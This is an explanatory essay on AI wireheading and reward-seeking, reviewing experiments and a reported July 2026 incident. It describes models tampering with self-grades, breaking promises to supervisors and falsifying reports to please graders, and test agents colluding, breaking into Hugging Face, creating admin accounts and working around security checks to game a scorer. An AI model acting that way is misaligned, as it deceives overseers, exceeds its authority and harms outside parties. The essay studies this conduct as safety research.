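Byrnes suggests that the brain has built-in detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person. The brain learns to recognise suffering while those detectors are active and mostly stops revising what it has learned when nobody is there. The learned reaction still operates at those times, so people can feel for an absent friend without gradually learning that they can gain by cheating one. Byrnes calls this account oversimplified.

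A commenter objected that for most of history people saw slaves suffer every day and had no moral problem with it. The commenter credited culture and reasoning with much of today's wider compassion. If so, copying the brain's mechanism into an AI would not be enough to make it care about everyone. But even then, a goal could survive alongside the pursuit of reward, as it must in a partial wirehead.

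### What to ask of a partial wirehead

Finding out which goals have survived is hard. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes offering an AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. Developers would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. This could reveal a wish for reward, but the essay accepts that an AI might conceal more ambitious goals, so showing that it has none is harder than finding goals that are cheap to satisfy.

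Byrnes also expects that if an AI locks in its desires partway through training, the result will depend on which desires it acquired first, and perhaps on chance differences between training runs. Developers who tested one AI might then learn little about another of the same design that they had trained separately.

They also need to know how far into the future each goal extends. Suppose the robot discounts reward with γ = 0.9 per day, but wants every fence in the country to be blue, however long that takes. The card keeps delivering reward while the robot plans, so a fifty-year project need not reduce its reward. Anyone who measured only how the robot discounts reward would wrongly conclude that it was short-sighted.

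An agent also has the most reason to protect its distant goals from change, much as Hibbard protects his by avoiding methamphetamine. But Byrnes points out that people welcome some changes in their desires as they grow older, so even a capable agent won't necessarily resist every correction.

Finally, developers should find out whether the agent can still predict and plan all the time, only some of the time, or not at all. A robot with a card over one lens has lost nothing it needs for planning. A part-time wirehead that can't think while its reward is at the maximum is easy to switch off during those hours, unless it has used the rest of the day to protect itself from being shut down.

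## What existing AI systems show

Existing AI systems tamper with their scores and stay capable while they do it. There is much less evidence that any of them cares about reward beyond its present task, and in none of the best-documented incidents did a system seize power to protect its reward.

Evidence about a real system bears on the dispute if it answers at least one of these questions:

1. Does the system interfere with its reward or score? If it doesn't, it isn't wireheading.
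2. Does it stay capable while it interferes? If it can no longer plan, people can easily switch it off.
3. Does it care about reward beyond the present task? If it doesn't, it has little reason to guard its reward channel for later.
4. Does it act to protect the source of its reward? The alarming view predicts that it will.

Language models are harder to judge this way than the fence-painting robot, which receives a stream of reward as it works. A language model usually gets reward only during training, when a *grader*, which may be a program or another model, scores its output and the training procedure adjusts the model based on the score. Researchers therefore study how models treat graders, including graders in tests that don't affect training.

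### Tampering with the score

Machines interfered with their scores well before current language models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes a 2017 case in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an early study of reward tampering in language models, compares the problem to teaching to the test, since a model can learn to meet the literal requirements of its training without learning what the training was meant to teach.

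David Africa and Hans Ting, who wrote the 2025 paper on self-evaluation, ran a simple experiment. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under each of three rules:

- In the control version, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward.
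- In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" version, the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Llama's self-grades on summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Control over the reward therefore explains only about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. The gap was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20, where right and wrong answers are clearer.

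The training procedure strengthened whatever behavior produced a high number, and the models could produce one by printing it. They didn't need to know what reward was or want it.

Africa and Ting also prove that if an agent can always get the maximum reward by tampering, tampering beats honest work at every discount factor, including γ = 0. So steep discounting, which can remove an agent's reason to seize power, doesn't remove its reason to tamper. The proof assumes that nobody can ever take away the option to tamper. This was also true in the experiment, so it couldn't show whether the models would have protected that option if it had been threatened.

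### Following the grader

Whenever a grader rewards honesty, an honest model behaves the same way as a model that acts only to get the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

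The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy then does what its documents say graders reward, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

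Stating the grader's preference in a prompt works less well, because a capable model may recognise the test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

They applied the method to saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

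| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any invented documents, so most of the effect came from convincing it that honesty would benefit it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar change in a second test, in which the model had an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator. The model also increasingly followed the grader on harmless coding style choices, although the strength of that trend varied between tests. In one example, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones.

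Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study, by MacDiarmid and others, as evidence that training a model on overt reward hacking can also make it misbehave on prompts unlike those it trained on. Developers can partly prevent this with "inoculation prompting", which means giving the model instructions that allow the hack. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, and 33 points for the ordinary version. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

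These results suggest that long training by reward can make a language model care strongly about its grader's approval, more strongly than Turner's prediction of "relatively weaker" values around reward implies. But the method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a way to avoid modification and keep some other goal. It also doesn't measure whether the model cares about approval on later tasks.

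### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI can exploit a particular software flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass.

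*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI-testing research organisation METR, describes what the agents did next. OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned tasks to one another and passed notes to newer agents when their own time was running out. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

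Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers the automated scorer expected without doing the tasks. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers, because it didn't check how the agents got them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that there would be such a check. They spent the following days trying to learn about it, fool it or alter it.

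METR used AI to analyse the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 agents mainly wanted the scorer information or access, and about 30 mainly wanted the solutions or records. OpenAI's account instead emphasises the search for solutions. METR's analysis addresses motives more directly, but METR's staff didn't have time to check the AI's classifications in detail.

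The agents remained capable throughout. They kept working for days, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to join in. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

However, these agents were still looking for a way to control their scores. Their behavior shows that pursuing a score needn't damage planning, but not what an agent does after securing the maximum score. The selfgrade experiment comes closer to that situation, though with much weaker models. Llama mostly stopped doing its tasks once its own grade set the reward. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right, so control over the reward didn't always lead to stupor.

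OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Most of it involved finding answers online or in old versions of files, which is reward hacking but not wireheading in the narrow sense. The agents' attempts to alter the records they expected a scorer to read come closer to wireheading.

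### Did the agents want reward itself?

The incident shows that agents will go to great lengths to get a passing score. It doesn't establish that they valued reward itself, because passing was also their assigned task. An agent determined to finish that task would have looked for a way past the scorer even if it didn't care about reward.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help others. An agent that cared only about its own reward would not do this if it still had a good chance of passing. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were almost out of time or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent with plenty of time left agreed under pressure from the others, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another cancelled a risky experiment to protect its own result.

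Agents may also have helped others out of habit. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and found that some had also learned during training to use improvised channels. METR found that some agents described their help as altruistic, while others followed a coordinator's orders.

In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the agents were less than a hundredth as likely to break into outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software from its public products. This suggests that a fixed desire for reward was not the whole cause. But a reward-seeker might also behave better if those instructions led it to expect a penalty for breaking in.

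### Looking past the present task

The clearest sign of concern beyond the present task comes from GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts of ordinary behavioural tests at Apollo Research, the model occasionally reasoned that developers might train future models on its present answers. It considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests didn't prompt it to think this way or mention training or future models.

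A model would need this kind of reasoning for deceptive alignment, but in the examples GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from elaborate reasoning about graders and rewards during training.

If they are right, reward-seeking can help produce foresight. But GLM-5.3 was trying to preserve goals, as a utility maximiser would, whereas a reward maximiser would care about its later goals only if they affected its reward. Its behaviour therefore shows that a current model can consider what happens after its present task, but not that it wants reward after that task.

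A model planning for later reward also has to judge correctly what will earn it, and models can get this wrong even on their current task. An article on OpenAI's alignment blog describes how a model may recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, even dangerous ones. By the end of training focused on abilities, the model's reasoning about tests was so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

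### Time horizon is not time preference

METR's "time horizon" measures a model's ability, not how far ahead it looks. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes in about half of its attempts. A model with a time horizon of 20 hours might place no value on anything that happens after its task ends, while a weaker model that fails at a one-hour job might value what happens over the next century. A longer time horizon may make a takeover more likely to succeed, but it doesn't show that a model would have a motive to attempt one.

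Researchers have tried to measure time preference more directly by offering models imaginary choices between money now and money later. Early results suggested that the models were very impatient. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT's choices implied yearly discount rates of about 170% to 220%, which make a dollar due in a year worth 31 to 37 cents now. The rate varied with the language of the question. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted more steeply than people.

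The more recent *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It used a standard 27-question test and estimated *k* at below 0.005 per day for the language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 due in a year is worth more than $35 today to the models and about $17 to people.

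These preferences were not stable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made one small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When the money was needed within one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B still chose the later payment about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Several of the strongest commercial models chose correctly in at least 95% of cases.

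The researchers could also change Qwen3-4B's time preference by altering its internal activity as it ran. Their strongest usable setting multiplied the odds of it favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, but stronger changes damaged its writing. Developers might eventually be able to monitor or adjust a model's time preference this way.

A model's answers about money may also reflect what it has learned about people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes a model's explanation of its choices between 20 cents in four weeks and slightly less money sooner. According to this explanation, the model had no preference of its own and had estimated how impatient people usually are. *EconEvals* (2025) has models choose on behalf of a user, so it tests their advice. Neither approach shows how a model would weigh its own future reward.

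A better test for wireheading would offer a model a lower score on its current task in return for higher scores on later ones. The model would have to believe the offer, and researchers would have to rule out that it was just following what it took to be their instructions.

### Protecting the source

METR's June 2026 progress report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an extreme action to gain long-term power.

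In the July incident, however, the agents did gain power. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on its systems. The agents also backed up their notes in case their computers reset, and worked around automated security checks that blocked their next step. But they seem to have done these things to pass their current tasks. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people, and no clear plan to keep getting reward after the tests ended.

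Some of the agents reacted mildly after Hugging Face locked them out. On July 13, one decided to wait in case service returned, and another told the other agents that its password no longer worked. A wirehead trying to protect its future reward would have had reason to prepare for this and look for a way back in. But METR's investigation covered events only up to that day, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued afterwards.

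In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that recent incidents came from models with persistent long-term goals. He thinks current models mostly seek rewards and graders' approval. But he warns that a model with a long-term goal could behave exactly like one that was gaming a test. A lack of visible attempts to protect reward is therefore weak evidence about a model's goals.
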